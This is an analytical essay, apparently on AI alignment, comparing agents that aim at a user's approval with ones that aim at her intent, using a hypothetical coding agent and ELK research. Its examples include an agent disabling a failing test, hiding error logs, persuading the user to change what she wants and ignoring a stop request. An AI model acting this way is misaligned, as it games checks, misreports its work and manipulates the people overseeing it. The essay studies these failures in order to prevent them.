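Their main example is close to Maria's. An assistant installs graphics drivers by running commands, and it can redirect the error messages so the user never sees them. A log without errors might mean the assistant left the system alone, or that it hid a failed installation. If the user reads such logs optimistically, the assistant learns to hide errors.

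Suppose a real repair is worth 10 to Maria, a disabled test is worth 0, and a green screen makes her 90% sure that the bug is gone. Both produce a green screen, so both look worth 9 to her. She overvalues the disabled test by 9 and undervalues the real repair by 1.

Lang and colleagues call it *deceptive inflation* when a policy makes raters overestimate it more than they would overestimate the best policy. They call it *overjustification* when a policy accepts a worse result so that raters underestimate it less. An agent that spends an afternoon documenting a sound repair would be overjustifying if Maria would rather it had spent the time on other work. They prove that if this kind of training produces a policy worse than the best one, that policy does at least one of these two things. If Maria knew exactly how the agent behaves, including how often it disables tests, and reasoned perfectly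 from that, her ratings would be right on average and the problem would go away. Lang and colleagues call this case unrealistic.

### Learning her wants from her ratings

An agent that aims at intent doesn't score its plans by b(ω), but it may still need to know b. If it uses Maria's ratings to learn what she wants, it has to know what she believed when she gave them. For example, if she didn't know that a test was disabled, her high rating doesn't show that she likes disabled tests.

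Lang and Forré (2025) build on this idea in *Modeling Human Beliefs about AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight*. They propose that developers model what evaluators believe about an AI's behaviour to interpret their feedback. Because nobody will have an exact model of those beliefs, they also work out a looser condition, called covering, and suggest using large pretrained models to build belief models that meet it.

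Knowing Maria's beliefs may still not be enough. Her rating of 9 for a green screen fits someone who values a repair at 10 and a disabled test at 0, since 90% of 10 is 9. It fits equally well someone who values both at 9 because she only wants a green screen. Lang and colleagues prove more generally that even if the AI knows the rater's beliefs exactly, the feedback determines the value of outcomes only up to a constant and a remainder they call the *ambiguity*. The ambiguity is zero in some settings and large enough in others to permit arbitrarily bad policies. Maria could remove hers by telling the agent what she wants, or by occasionally reading the code so that her ratings sometimes distinguish a repair from a disabled test.

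### Wanting the same thing, or wanting what she wants

An agent trained on requests like Maria's might also learn an aim that doesn't involve her, such as fixing bugs. Such an agent compares c(s′) with a fixed condition, "the bug is gone", which would be the same if Maria had never existed. It has to know her concepts, or at least the ordinary concepts of a bug and a due date, but not what she wants, what she believes or how she rates results. It also has no reason to disable the test, because that doesn't fix the bug.

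Philosophers use the terms *de re* and *de dicto* to distinguish this agent from one that aims at whatever Maria wants. *Clarifying "AI Alignment"* specifies that Christiano means his definition of alignment *de dicto*, roughly "as described", meaning that the AI's aim is to do whatever the operator wants. On the *de re* reading, or "about the thing", the AI aims at some particular thing that happens to be what the operator wants. The assistant who buys apples for an operator who prefers oranges is aligned de dicto but not de re. The bug-fixing agent is the reverse, since it tries to do something Maria wants, but not because she wants it.

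While Maria wants bugs fixed, nobody could tell the two agents apart by their work, but they can act differently when she wants something else. Suppose an auditor is about to examine the February invoices, and Maria asks the agent to leave the program as it was when it produced them. An agent that aims at what she wants leaves the bug alone, while one that aims at fixing bugs has a reason to repair it. If she changes her mind halfway through a repair and tells the second agent to stop, it also has a reason to carry on.

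They also differ in when they ask questions. By Christiano's definition, an aligned AI should decide whether to ask about apples and oranges by weighing how much the choice matters to the operator, how sure it already is, and how annoying the question would be. An agent that aims to fix bugs will ask Maria a question only if the answer helps it fix a bug.

Varied training requests would probably rule out an agent whose only aim is to fix bugs, but they might not rule out one that does whatever a request literally asks. That agent needs to know what the words mean to speakers in general, though it doesn't need to know anything about Maria in particular. If she writes "get the tests passing", disabling the failing test arguably complies. To see that she didn't want that, an agent has to know something about her, or at least about people who make such requests.

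| What the agent aims at | What she wants (d) | What she believes on seeing the result (b) | Her rating habits | Translation of the situation (c) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The bug being gone | No | No | No | Yes |
| What the request literally asks | No, only ordinary word meanings | No | No | Yes |
| What Maria wanted | Yes | Only to learn d from her ratings | Only to learn d from her ratings | Yes |
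| A high rating | Usually | Yes | Yes | No |

Predicting a person's ratings usually requires knowing what they want, but a simple cue is sometimes enough. If Maria only ever asks for bug fixes and gives a high rating whenever the screen is green, an agent can predict her ratings from the colour without representing anything she wants. Across thousands of different requests, no single cue would be enough, and predicting the ratings would require knowing what each person wanted.

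In the general case, then, the AI needs d both to do what she wanted and to get a high rating. Beyond d, the first aim requires a translation of the situation, and the second requires knowledge of a person's beliefs and rating habits. This is very close to the choice between the direct translator and the human simulator. The number of bits each aim requires depends on how much of this the AI already has.

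Christiano prefers the de dicto reading because the de re reading includes problems that he considers less urgent and likely to need different techniques. The table suggests a reason to prefer the de re reading. An agent that aims at a fixed thing needs less knowledge of people and gains nothing by influencing Maria's opinions. But it has no reason to follow her when she wants something new.

### Why intent needs a date

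A robber who tampers with the SmartVault's camera changes what people see but not where the diamond is. Influencing Maria, however, can change the very thing that the satisfaction question is about.

Suppose the agent can't find the bug. Instead it persuades Maria, over several reasonable-sounding messages, that almost nobody issues invoices on 29 February and that what she really needs before Friday's meeting is a clean test screen. The agent then disables the test and tells her so, and she is pleased. Now d is "the screen is green", which matches both c(s′) and b(ω). If someone asked a direct translator "Does Maria have what she wants?", it would truthfully answer yes.

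So a reporter can be honest about the code and about Maria's mind and still not catch the agent. The question has to specify a time. The answer to "Does Maria have what she wanted when she made the request?" is no, and nothing the agent does afterwards can change that, because the request is in the past. This is the reason to define intent as what a person wanted at the time of asking.

Christiano and colleagues treat a more extreme form of this problem. In their example, a brilliant marketer carefully chooses a ten-second advertisement for someone to watch, and five years later that person decides to spend his time making paperclips. An AI that judges outcomes by his later conclusions would rate this one excellent. Christiano and colleagues don't expect the narrow version of ELK to catch this, because it can't distinguish random influences on a person from a clever plan that works for reasons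 the person doesn't understand. Instead they would compare many possible futures that look equally good to him beforehand. In nearly all of them he saw a different advertisement and thinks making paperclips is a bad idea, so the one future where he favors it has little effect on the judgment.

They also want to separate the person who evaluates a future from the people who live in it, so that an AI gains nothing by making those people easy to please. They admit that the evaluator and those people may have different preferences, and that asking an AI about futures that won't happen may be a separate open problem.

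*AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote and colleagues, 2024) shows that choosing a date is harder over long periods. The paper adds a variable θ to the standard mathematical model of an agent acting over time. θ represents the person's state of mind, which covers preferences, beliefs and emotions. The agent's actions can change θ, and each value of θ has its own reward function R_θ, which scores what happens. In one example, an AI system can expose Bob to conspiracy theories. Bob initially scores this at −100, but once the material has turned him into a conspiracy theorist, he scores each further exposure at +100. What the AI should do depends on whether it uses Bob's original scores or his later ones.

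| Whose scores count | What the AI maximises | What the best policy does |
|---|---|---|
| Bob as he is at each step | The sum of R_θt over all steps t | Always influences him, if there are at least three steps |
| Bob as he is at the end | The sum of R_θH, where H is the last step | Influences him, even if there is only one step |
| Bob as he was at the start | The sum of R_θ0 over all steps | Leaves him alone if he starts without the theories; keeps him in them if he starts with them |

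Carroll and colleagues compare recommender systems that maximise clicks to the objective that scores each step by Bob's state at that step. Standard training on people's ratings is closer to the objective that uses his final state, because people compare a model's responses after reading them, when the responses have already had their effect.

Using the starting date protects Maria, but it also has drawbacks. If Bob begins as a conspiracy theorist and happens to recover, an AI that serves the original Bob will try to change him back. Carroll and colleagues call this *lock-in*. In another example, adapted from the philosopher Derek Parfit, Derek's greatest ambition is to be a poet, even though it wouldn't make him happy. An AI that serves this ambition encourages him until he becomes one, and the new Derek dislikes the life and scores it at −10 a step. The AI has changed what Derek wants by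 serving his original want, even though its objective ignores his later wants.

Carroll and colleagues compare eight objectives, and each either has flaws of this sort or is so cautious that the AI may do nothing. Their most cautious proposal requires every version of the person that the AI could bring about to prefer the AI's policy to inaction, and in Bob's case only inaction meets that requirement.

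Most of this trouble comes from letting one want govern years of a person's life. Maria's request takes an hour, and a want that lapses when the job is finished can't lock her into much. But she may say halfway through that she wants something different, and an agent that ignored her because of her original intent would be intolerable. The agent can treat her new request as a new want with its own date. If she changed her mind because of what the agent told her, though, whether the new request should count depends on how the agent persuaded her. An agent that truthfully points out a second error in the tax calculation has also influenced her, and she would want it to. Carroll and colleagues consider scoring outcomes by the preferences a person would have had without the AI, which would discount the messages about 29 February and the tax error alike.

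Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment*, take such cases as a reason to stop aiming at preferences. They argue that it is unclear what alignment with one person means once that person's preferences change or conflict across contexts. They would align a narrow AI to standards specific to its task, and a general assistant to the ideal of a good assistant, on terms that the people affected have agreed. For a coding agent, this comes close to aiming at the bug itself, plus norms such as not disabling tests without permission. Much of the target would then no longer depend on what Maria has in mind, but the agent would still have to find out which bug she meant.

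Developers' evidence of what Maria wanted also depends on when they ask her. If they ask after the agent has changed her mind, she may sincerely say that a green screen was always the point. A human simulator trained on such answers would repeat this, whereas a direct translator would report what she wanted when she made the request. Developers can reduce this difference by having her write down what she wants before the agent starts, but she will leave out whatever she takes for granted, which may well include that nobody will switch off the test.

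## Recounting complexity when the target is in a human mind

The simplicity arguments about the vault compare two ways of answering a question about a diamond. When the target is what Maria wanted, the count must also include the bits needed to represent her wants. The figures below are invented, like those for Christiano's two heads, and only show which bits count toward both candidates and which count toward one.

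### If the agent has to build its own human model

In the main ELK argument, the reporter doesn't reuse a human model from the predictor. Suppose describing how a person forms beliefs from a video takes 40,000 bits and translating the predictor's concepts takes 10,000. The direct translator is then 30,000 bits shorter than the human simulator.

Maria's case adds 10,000 bits to describe what people want when they make requests, and 1,000 bits to describe their rating habits. An agent that aims at a high rating needs her beliefs, wants and habits, which take 51,000 bits. An agent that aims to give her what she wanted needs her wants and the translation, which take 20,000 bits. Both agents need her wants, so those 10,000 bits cancel. The agent that aims at intent is simpler by 31,000 bits, about the same as the translator's advantage over the human simulator.

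This count underestimates the complexity of intent, because it assumes that an AI can describe what people want without describing what they believe. Maria types "get the tests passing" because she thinks the tests check the due dates. A colleague who thinks the test itself is faulty might type the same words and want someone to rewrite the test. To infer what a speaker wants from her words, an agent needs some model of her beliefs, and much of that model is the same machinery that predicts what she will conclude when she sees the tests pass. If the agent needs all of that machinery, describing intent takes 60,000 bits, 9,000 more than describing approval.

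| Candidate | Beliefs | Wants | Rating habits | Translation | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human simulator in the vault | 40,000 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 40,000 |
| Direct translator in the vault | 0 | 0 | 0 | 10,000 | 10,000 |
| Approval | 40,000 | 10,000 | 1,000 | 0 | 51,000 |
| Intent, if wants don't require beliefs | 0 | 10,000 | 0 | 10,000 | 20,000 |
| Intent, if wants require beliefs | 40,000 | 10,000 | 0 | 10,000 | 60,000 |
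| The literal request | 0 | 0 | 0 | 10,000 | 10,000 |

In the vault example, the translator is simpler than the simulator because only the simulator has to model how people form beliefs. If pursuing intent also requires that model, the remaining comparison is between translation and people's rating habits, and the habits are probably simpler. But an agent can understand a request without knowing which doctored screens would fool the person who made it, so it can leave out part of the belief model. The complexity of intent therefore lies between that of translation alone and that of translation plus the full belief model, though it is hard to say where.

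The translator keeps its full complexity advantage when the aim requires no model of a human. Doing what the request literally asks requires only the translation, and aiming to get rid of the bug takes perhaps 500 bits, because it involves a single concept.

### If the AI already has a human model

An AI that forecasts what people type or complain about already models people. Given that model, Christiano's simulating head needs only 1,000 bits to point to the recorded answer, while the translating head needs 10,000 to describe English. But an agent that pursues human intent can reuse the model too. If the model includes what Maria wanted, the agent can point to that instead of describing it from scratch.

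The pointer to a want is probably a little longer than the pointer to a rating. A rating sits in one known place in the record, but the human model holds many things similar to what Maria wanted when she asked, such as what she wants now, what she would say she wanted, what her manager wants, and what people who send such requests usually want. The pointer to her want has to exclude all of these. If that takes 1,500 bits, the content question requires only 500 bits more than approval, and most of the simulator's 9,000-bit advantage is gone.

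An agent can act on what a person wants without putting it into words. A reporter that has to answer "What did Maria want?" in English must put it into words, and the simplest way to do that is to predict what she would have said if someone had asked her when she sent the request. This makes the reporter a human simulator, but a fairly harmless one, because it simulates the person the question is about, at a time when the agent has done nothing that could mislead her.

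### Where the cost of translation comes back

To answer the satisfaction question, the AI also has to compare what Maria wants with the true state of the program. The number of bits this adds depends on how the AI stores what she wants. If it uses its own concepts, the feature it relies on when checking due dates in code also appears in its representation of what Maria wants, and the comparison adds perhaps 500 bits, for a total of 2,000. If it uses Maria's concepts, because those best predict what she will say, it also needs the translation c. The total is then 12,000 bits, and approval is simpler by a wider margin than in Christiano's example.

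*[ASoT] Some thoughts on human abstractions* gives a reason to expect a long translation in very capable systems. It describes a hypothetical AI that uses most of its circuits to make its best guess about the world, and perhaps a separate set, with more humanlike concepts, to predict people. The more capable the model, the further its own concepts are likely to drift from human ones. What a person wants would then stay easy to find among the circuits that predict people, but the translation into the AI's own concepts would get longer.

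The essay also describes a person in a room with a computer that simulates every molecule. Understanding that you are asking what is *actually* going on doesn't help this person much, because they still have to make sense of the simulation. An agent that knows exactly what Maria wants can be stuck in the same way. Her invoicing program is a mild case, since people write code for other people to read. A request about a chemical plant or a financial market could be much harder.

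The predictor also has less reason to compute satisfaction than approval. Maria's behaviour depends on what she wants and believes. Whether the program does what she wanted affects her only once she finds out, for example when a customer complains about an invoice in March. A predictor that only has to forecast her rating at the end of the afternoon doesn't need to compare the program with what she wanted. One that has to forecast the next few months needs something close to that comparison, because the complaints depend on whether the two match. So training on longer forecasts might make satisfaction simpler to point to.

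Christiano's scheme for offsetting the translating head's complexity only partly helps here. It describes the heads first and the people afterwards, and saves bits by requiring the heads to agree. This works for English because the language can be described before its speakers, but a pointer to what people want has nothing to refer to until the people have been described. The head could reserve a place in the human model for what people want and require their ratings to agree with whatever ends up there, but the second stage, which describes the people, could meet that condition by putting the predicted rating there. The scheme might therefore offset the bits needed for the translation, but not those needed to locate what people want.

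### An AI with no wants to point to

This assumes that the AI's model of people contains something like wants, which it may not. Christiano and colleagues imagine an AI that makes long-term predictions from alien principles about memes and sociology, without referring to the beliefs or preferences of individual people. They think one could translate those principles into predictions about individuals, and that the AI should still predict well what individuals say. But if its concepts are so different from ours, training may produce the human simulator instead of the real mapping.

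Such an AI might predict that people in small firms approve work late on a Thursday if the test screen is green, and that certain follow-up messages tend to come after the phrase "get the tests passing". It would forecast Maria's rating as well as any other system, because her rating is among the things it has to forecast. But it would have no internal representation of her wish for correct due dates. An agent built on this AI would need rules for constructing what she wants from social patterns. Suppose those rules take 20,000 bits.

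| What the agent aims at | The AI represents wants | The AI does not represent wants |
|---|---|---|
| A high rating | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Identifying what Maria wanted | 1,500 | 20,000 |
| Giving her what she wanted | 2,000 or 12,000 | 30,500 |
| What the request literally asks | 10,000 | 10,000 |
| The bug being gone | 500 | 500 |

Approval adds the same complexity in both columns because developers record the ratings, so any predictor that fits the data has to produce them, whatever concepts it uses. Developers have no such record of what people want. If they ruled out approval as the AI's aim, the simplest remaining aim that fits varied requests would often be to do what people literally ask. Giving people what they wanted is simpler only if the AI represents wants in its own concepts.

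An ontology mismatch about minds can also come from too much detail. If a predictor simulated Maria's neurons one by one, the agent would need rules for finding a want among them. A mismatch about minds can occur without a mismatch about things, or the reverse. An AI might think about invoices much as people do but about people in a completely foreign way. Only a mismatch about things matters for the diamond, only a mismatch about minds matters for the content question, and both matter for the satisfaction question.

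Christiano and colleagues worry most about messier mismatches, in which the AI's concepts are neither higher-level nor lower-level versions of human ones. They note that large language models contain some structures that people recognise and many that they don't. It seems less likely that such a model would lack any concept like wanting, because people write about wants constantly and the concept helps predict their writing. This is a reason to take the left-hand column seriously for language models, but a weaker one for an AI that learned mainly from prices, sensors or video.

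### Whether the other penalties transfer

The ELK researchers considered penalties on things other than length. These work differently for the content question and the satisfaction question.

| The penalty falls on | The diamond | What Maria wanted | Whether she got it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Computing time | Favours the translator until translation gets slow | Makes little difference | Favours intent if raters check carefully |
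| Reliance on late variables | Fails if someone rigs the camera first | Favours intent | Fails if the agent rigs the test first |
| Working with many predictors | Fails if the predictor is simple to describe | Favours intent only slightly | Weaker than for the diamond |
| Inconsistency across cases | Might favour the translator | Gives a simple extra test | Much the same as for the diamond |
| Modelling people | Fails if the simulator is disguised | Removes intent | Removes intent |

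In the vault, a penalty on computing time favours the translator, because only the translator can look up its answer in what the predictor has already worked out. If the AI already models Maria, it has worked out both what she wants and how she will rate the result, so an agent aiming at either one can look up its answer. The penalty may even favour a crude cue, because reading the colour of the screen is faster than reading anything about Maria.

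Approval takes longer to compute when raters do more work. If Maria reads every line the agent changed, the agent has to predict what she will notice in a thousand lines of code to predict her rating. An agent that aims at what she wanted only has to check whether it disabled the test. Christiano and colleagues similarly suggest looking for training cases that are as demanding as possible for a bad reporter but easy for anyone who knows what really happened. They have no general method for making such cases and would rely on highly skilled labellers. A time penalty therefore favours intent over approval most when people review work carefully, which is also when they are hardest to fool.

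Christiano and colleagues would also accept a partial success. If the fastest bad reporter had to do some honest translation, developers might extract that part using *imitative generalization*, a proposed method that searches for information people can use to do a task well themselves. In Maria's case, unless a simple cue is enough, an agent can't predict her rating without working out what she wants. Developers might therefore be able to recover what she wants from a system that aims only at her approval, but they would still lack the translation needed to check whether she got it.

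Penalizing reliance on late variables suits intent better than it suits the diamond. Maria first wants something, then the agent acts, the program changes, the screen shows a result, she draws a conclusion, and she gives a rating. A predictor that works forward in time can represent what she wants before it has evaluated any of the agent's plans, but it can predict her rating only at the end. The advantage disappears if the predictor works backwards, for instance by inferring what she wanted from a complaint she makes later.

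The satisfaction question has the same weakness as the vault example, where a careful robber rigs the camera before deciding whether to steal. Suppose the agent disables the test first and only afterwards decides whether to repair the date calculation. Once the test is disabled, the predictor can predict that the screen will be green and that Maria will be pleased, but not yet whether the invoices will be right. A component that saves time by stopping as soon as it finds either that the bug will be gone or that Maria will think it is will report a success at that point.

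A pointer to what Maria wants depends on where this particular predictor stores wants, while a pointer to her rating works with any predictor that stores ratings in the same format. Penalising reporters that work with many predictors therefore favours intent, just as it favours the translator in the vault example. The benefit is smaller here, because the penalty relies on the idea that a translator's parameters also reveal a lot about the predictor, and a short pointer reveals very little.

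An appendix by Christiano and colleagues suggests a further problem. They point out that a human simulator describes the human part of the predictor as well as a translator does, since each fully determines how the person answers questions. Any advantage the translator has must therefore come from the rest of the predictor, which covers the physical world. That part is irrelevant to the content question, because the whole target lies in the human part.

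Maria's intent is fixed when she makes a request, so developers can test a reporter by varying what the agent does afterwards and asking each time what she wanted. The answer should never change. A reporter that predicts what she will say afterwards fails this test, because a pleasant result or a persuasive message changes what she says. A reporter that predicts what she would have said at the time of the request passes, and that answer is usually close to the truth. Developers can't use this test in the vault case, because the diamond's location does depend on the plan.

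For the satisfaction question, developers can compare runs that differ only in how visible the trick is. In one run the agent deletes the test from a file Maria reads, and in the other it switches the test off in a settings file she never opens. If a reporter answers that she got what she wanted in only the second run, it is probably reporting her opinion. To look consistent, a bad reporter has to predict where people's expectations go wrong. Christiano and colleagues suggest that it could learn to do this with little added complexity from an intermediate model only twice the size of the human's. This is no harder when the question is about what someone wants.

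### Penalties on modelling people

Some contestants for ARC's prizes targeted the human simulator more directly, by penalising any reporter that contains a model of a person. One entry, which earned an honourable mention, proposed making the reporter "mind-blind". Developers would train one model to predict what a person believes about a situation, and a second model, the detector, to predict the first model's internal activity from the reporter's. They would then train the reporter to answer correctly and make the detector fail. The aim was for the reporter to hold no information useful for simulating a human. Testing whether it could simulate one would not be enough, since a devious reporter could easily pretend to be bad at the task.

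This is a sensible goal for a question about a diamond, because the direct translator doesn't need a model of a person. But if the question is what Maria wanted, the honest reporter has to represent that. A model that predicts her beliefs and ratings will contain much of the same information, so the detector will find it in both, and the penalty will remove the honest reporter along with the simulator. Only aims that involve no human model survive, such as making the bug go away or doing what the request literally says. An agent trained under this penalty would tend towards literal compliance, so Maria would have to word her requests carefully.

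The Alignment Research Center describes related proposals, including one that measures how much developers have to change a reporter before it predicts human behaviour well, and another that looks for structural similarities between the reporter and a model known to predict people. It rejects all proposals of this kind because a human simulator could be disguised. Cryptographers consider it plausible that a program can be scrambled so that it gives the same outputs but nobody can adapt it to another purpose, and simpler scrambling would defeat each of the concrete proposals. If simulating a human is much simpler than translating, a scrambled simulator is still simpler than a translator, and it passes the test.

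Applied to intent, such a penalty could do the opposite of what developers want by catching an undisguised model of Maria's wants and missing a disguised model of her ratings. But disguising a model takes extra bits. If the AI stores wants in its own concepts, the approval model is only 1,000 bits shorter in the count above, and scrambling it might add that many. In the vault, the assumed gap is much larger, so a simulator can be disguised and still be simpler.

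A narrower penalty might not apply to representations of Maria's intent. Developers could train the detector only on what Maria believes after seeing the result, and hold her request fixed across the training cases. Her intent would then be the same every time, so representing it wouldn't help the detector. This is speculative, and the penalty would still miss a scrambled model of her beliefs.

Another group of entries would compress the predictor's internal state so that it can still be used to answer questions but no longer shows what a person will believe. An equivalent for Maria would keep what she wrote and the state of the code but discard the test screen. The Alignment Research Center objects that the most efficient compression might use a human simulator, encoding which of the situations she can imagine are likely and discarding everything that means nothing to her. It isn't sure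 that such a compression is computationally feasible, and it accepts that the approach makes a bad reporter's job harder.

### Whether training on human data makes wants cheap to find

*Alignment By Default* makes the most hopeful case for intent, suggesting that a predictive model may already represent human values. John Wentworth, who wrote the essay, has since clarified that he thinks the *things people care about* are natural concepts, ones that many different learners would arrive at. He gave about 70% probability to that claim together with the general hypothesis that such concepts exist, and later raised the figure to at least 85%. He is less certain that human values are themselves a natural concept.

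That distinction affects the count of bits. If trees, diamonds and due dates are natural concepts, the AI's concepts resemble Maria's and the translation c is short. A short c makes the satisfaction question simpler to answer, and it simplifies the direct translator in the vault just as much. The shortness of c is weaker evidence about whether the AI has a simple representation of what Maria wanted, which the content question depends on. Natural concepts still help a little with that question, because a want is partly made up of the things it is about.

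Supporters of this view also argue that if the representation already exists, training may lead the system to use it before any more complicated proxy, because using it is a quick way to do well on a new task. Continued training might later find a proxy that fits the data slightly better. Whether the system keeps its original aim then depends on when training stops, so comparing description lengths can't settle the question.

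The main objection is that a predictor of human text also has concepts for what people *say* they value, one for each group whose opinions it has learned. If the training data consist of what people say, one of these concepts will probably fit the data better than the concept of what people actually value, and having more of them makes this more likely. At least one participant in the discussion of Wentworth's essay expects alignment by default to fail for this reason, even if natural concepts exist. In Maria's case, the concept "what a user rates highly after looking at the screen" fits her ratings exactly, because that is how the developers obtained them.

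Wentworth's answer was to use data too noisy to reveal the process that produced them. Whether that works depends on the kind of noise. If Maria sometimes clicks the wrong button at random, no model can predict which ratings are slips, so the slips count equally against approval and intent. But the mistakes that make approval dangerous are systematic. If she gives a high rating whenever a disabled test turns the screen green, an agent that aims at approval predicts all of those mistakes, while an agent that aims at intent predicts none. Enough of these ratings would cancel any advantage intent had in description length, as wrong labels would in the vault.

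Mistakes of this kind affect the content question less, because Maria can say what she wanted before any result exists to mislead her. A short pointer also takes fewer labels to find. A yes-or-no label carries at most one bit, so developers need at least about 1,500 labels to pick out a 1,500-bit pointer and at least 12,000 for a 12,000-bit head. With fewer labels, they can tolerate a higher error rate and still expect an error-free set. But Christiano and colleagues warn against getting this efficiency by letting the reporter share parameters with the predictor, because that could also favour the human simulator. The pointer is short because it reuses the AI's model of Maria, so developers who want it have to accept that risk.

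Ratings also reflect habits that aren't mistakes, such as marking down terse replies. An agent that aims at approval can predict these habits too, unless developers train only on clear-cut cases. The same remedy applies to quirks of phrasing in the vault example.

### How well description length predicts what training finds

Under a strict simplicity prior, even a 500-bit difference in description length is decisive. But gradient descent doesn't strictly apply such a prior, and there are several reasons to doubt that training favors the shortest description in practice.

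A target with a short description can still be hard to find in training. *[ASoT] Some thoughts on human abstractions* credits Collin Burns with an argument that the direct translator has a short description. A list of correct answers to questions that no one can currently answer, such as whether the Riemann hypothesis is true, could single it out. If such a list exists, it limits how long the translator's description can be. A list of cases in which people approved of something they didn't want could single out satisfaction in the same way. The essay says this argument could be right but is of little practical use. Stating a hard problem is enough to specify its solution, if it has one, but the solution may still be extremely complicated when written as a neural network, and what matters in training is how hard that network is to find.

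Complexity also depends on where training starts. Developers rarely train an agent like Maria's from scratch. They start with a network that has already learned to predict text, and gradient descent then behaves roughly as if it penalised distance from the starting weights. The relevant description length is therefore that of the change, and using a concept the network already represents adds little to it. This supports the idea of pointing to existing concepts, but it favours approval as well as intent, because a network trained on millions of product reviews and forum votes already represents fairly well what people rate highly.

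A network is also unlikely to develop machinery that its training never requires. If no training case depends on the difference between a working repair and a convincing one, the translation may never form. The same essay points out that the model then couldn't produce the truth even if it understood that people were asking for it. Counting bits compares two complete candidates, and in such a case one of them might not exist.

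The trained system might also plan its own way to a low loss. Christiano and colleagues think that a sufficiently powerful system of this kind could tell whether an input might have appeared in training, and might behave very differently on inputs that couldn't have. The length of the question-answering component would then be of little help in predicting how the system behaves after training.

Later work hasn't closed the gap, since ARC's 2025 and 2026 results concern networks with random weights. Christiano and colleagues write the complexity penalty as the sum of the squared weights, which they say is probably not the most realistic choice. There is reasonable evidence that neural networks tend to learn simple functions, but much of it comes from problems small enough for researchers to list the possible functions. It doesn't show that training can distinguish two candidates that differ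 by a few hundred bits in a network of a trillion bits.

That makes the large gaps in these counts more believable than the small ones. If an AI has no representation of wants, approval is nearly 30,000 bits shorter than giving Maria what she wanted, and a training process with even a rough preference for simplicity would probably favor approval. If the AI stores her wants in its own concepts, the gap is 1,000 bits, and the choice of training cases, the starting weights or when training stops could each decide the outcome.

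## Whether simplicity can pick out wants from behaviour

The counts above measure how much it takes to describe what Maria wanted, but they assume that the evidence about her is enough to determine what she wanted. Most of the evidence an AI has about a person is what that person does and says. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, argue that behaviour doesn't determine what anyone wants, even for an AI that predicts the person perfectly and prefers simple explanations. The problem arises because people make mistakes about how to get what they want, so it has no direct counterpart in the vault example.

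### Planners and rewards

Armstrong and Mindermann model a person as two parts. A *reward function* R represents what the person wants by scoring every action in every situation from −1 to 1. A *planner* p turns a reward function into a *policy* π, a rule that determines the person's action in each situation. The planner contains everything between wanting and doing, such as foresight, false beliefs and bad habits. A pair (p, R) fits a person if p(R) = π.

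They make the AI's task as easy as they can by supposing it already knows the person's whole policy, including what the person would do in situations that never come up. It has nothing left to learn by watching and only has to work out how the policy divides into planner and reward.

Their first theorem is that any reward function can fit any policy, because for any policy π there is a planner that returns π whatever reward function it receives. So without some assumption about the planner, even a complete record of what a person would do cannot rule out any account of what they want.

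An AI in this position can do badly. Suppose it must choose between two options for Maria, each worth anything from −1 to 1 to her. The wrong choice could leave her 2 worse off. Tossing a coin limits the worst expected loss to 1, and no rule guarantees a smaller one. Armstrong and Mindermann borrow a general version of this result, in which, whatever the AI does, its loss under some reward function is at least half of the worst possible.

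Results of this kind usually go away once a learner favours simple hypotheses. Their main claim is that this one doesn't.

### A missed deadline

Suppose Maria has to send her accountant a summary every month, due on Friday morning. It takes a day, so she must start by Thursday. She spends Thursday on other work, then finishes the summary on Monday after the accountant phones.

The ordinary explanation is that she wants to be on time but procrastinates. Suppose being on time is worth 1 to her, doing the day's work is worth −0.6, getting the accountant off the phone is worth 0.8, and she gives half weight to anything that comes after today. On Thursday, being on time counts for only 0.5, which isn't enough to outweigh the −0.6, so she puts the work off. On Monday, the same work brings her 0.8 at once, so she does it.

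Other pairs produce exactly the same behaviour, but an AI that adopted their rewards would treat her very differently.

| Explanation | Planner | Reward | What an AI serving this reward does |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | Gives half weight to the future | Being on time is good | Helps her finish by Thursday |
| Perfectly rational | Picks the highest-scoring action | 1 for whatever she actually does, 0 for anything else | Keeps her doing exactly what she does now |
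| Indifferent | Produces her actions whatever the reward | 0 for everything | Anything at all |
| Anti-rational | Picks the lowest-scoring action | −1 for whatever she actually does, 0 for anything else | Gets her to do anything else |
| Reversed | Flips every score, then gives half weight to the future | Being on time is bad | Makes sure the summary is late |

Armstrong and Mindermann call the perfectly rational, indifferent and anti-rational planner-reward pairs *degenerate*. These pairs fit any person's behaviour because each copies the person's policy into its planner or its reward.

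### How long each explanation is

Simplicity here means the length of the shortest program that produces something, which is the most general form of description length. A short instruction, "apply p to R", recovers the policy from any pair (p, R), so no pair can be much shorter than the shortest program for the policy. Each degenerate pair consists of the policy and a short wrapper. For the perfectly rational pair, the wrapper is "score 1 if the action matches this policy" and "pick the highest score". If the policy takes a million bits and a wrapper takes 50, the degenerate pairs take 1,000,050 bits, and no other pair can be more than a few dozen bits shorter.

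The size of the wrapper depends on the programming language. A contrived language could encode the ordinary explanation as a single symbol, so the proof covers only languages in which the basic operations can be written in little code. What makes a language reasonable in general is an open problem.

The same reasoning shows that the reversed pair is about as long as the ordinary one, since it only adds two changes of sign. Even a small difference in length would still matter under a strict simplicity prior, because 20 extra bits make a hypothesis about a million times less likely. But a program that minimises a score is as short as one that maximises it, so any advantage the prior gives one pair reflects how someone wrote the program rather than anything about Maria.

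Armstrong and Mindermann also conjecture that the ordinary explanation is longer than the degenerate ones, because it has to contain so much detail. In one experiment, the last digits of people's social security numbers changed how much they would pay for goods, and the effect seemed stronger for chocolate than for wine. A full account of what these people want has to separate what chocolate is really worth to them from the effect of the digits, and do the same for every other bias.

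They also argue that the policy doesn't determine where the dividing line goes. Researchers have found that Americans and Indians explain the same behaviour differently. People also disagree about which choice is rational in a well-known betting puzzle, and sometimes change their minds when someone argues with them. Choosing one division therefore requires information about the person choosing it. Philosophers and economists have long looked for a simple rule and haven't found one.

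These are good reasons to think the ordinary explanation is complex, but the conjecture requires it to be more complex than the shortest program for the behaviour. Perhaps the shortest way to generate everything Maria does is to write down her wants and her habits and run them together. The ordinary pair would then be the million-bit program, and the degenerate pairs would be 50 bits longer. The wrapping trick works on physics too, since one could treat the entire history of the universe as its starting conditions and add a law that does nothing. Physicists have still found laws by preferring simple ones.

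Rival laws of physics usually disagree about some experiment that nobody has run yet, whereas the pairs in the table agree about everything Maria would ever do. The conjecture may well be right, since the shortest program for a human being may not have a part that corresponds to wants. But it is still a conjecture, and only the near-tie in simplicity between a want and its opposite holds without it.

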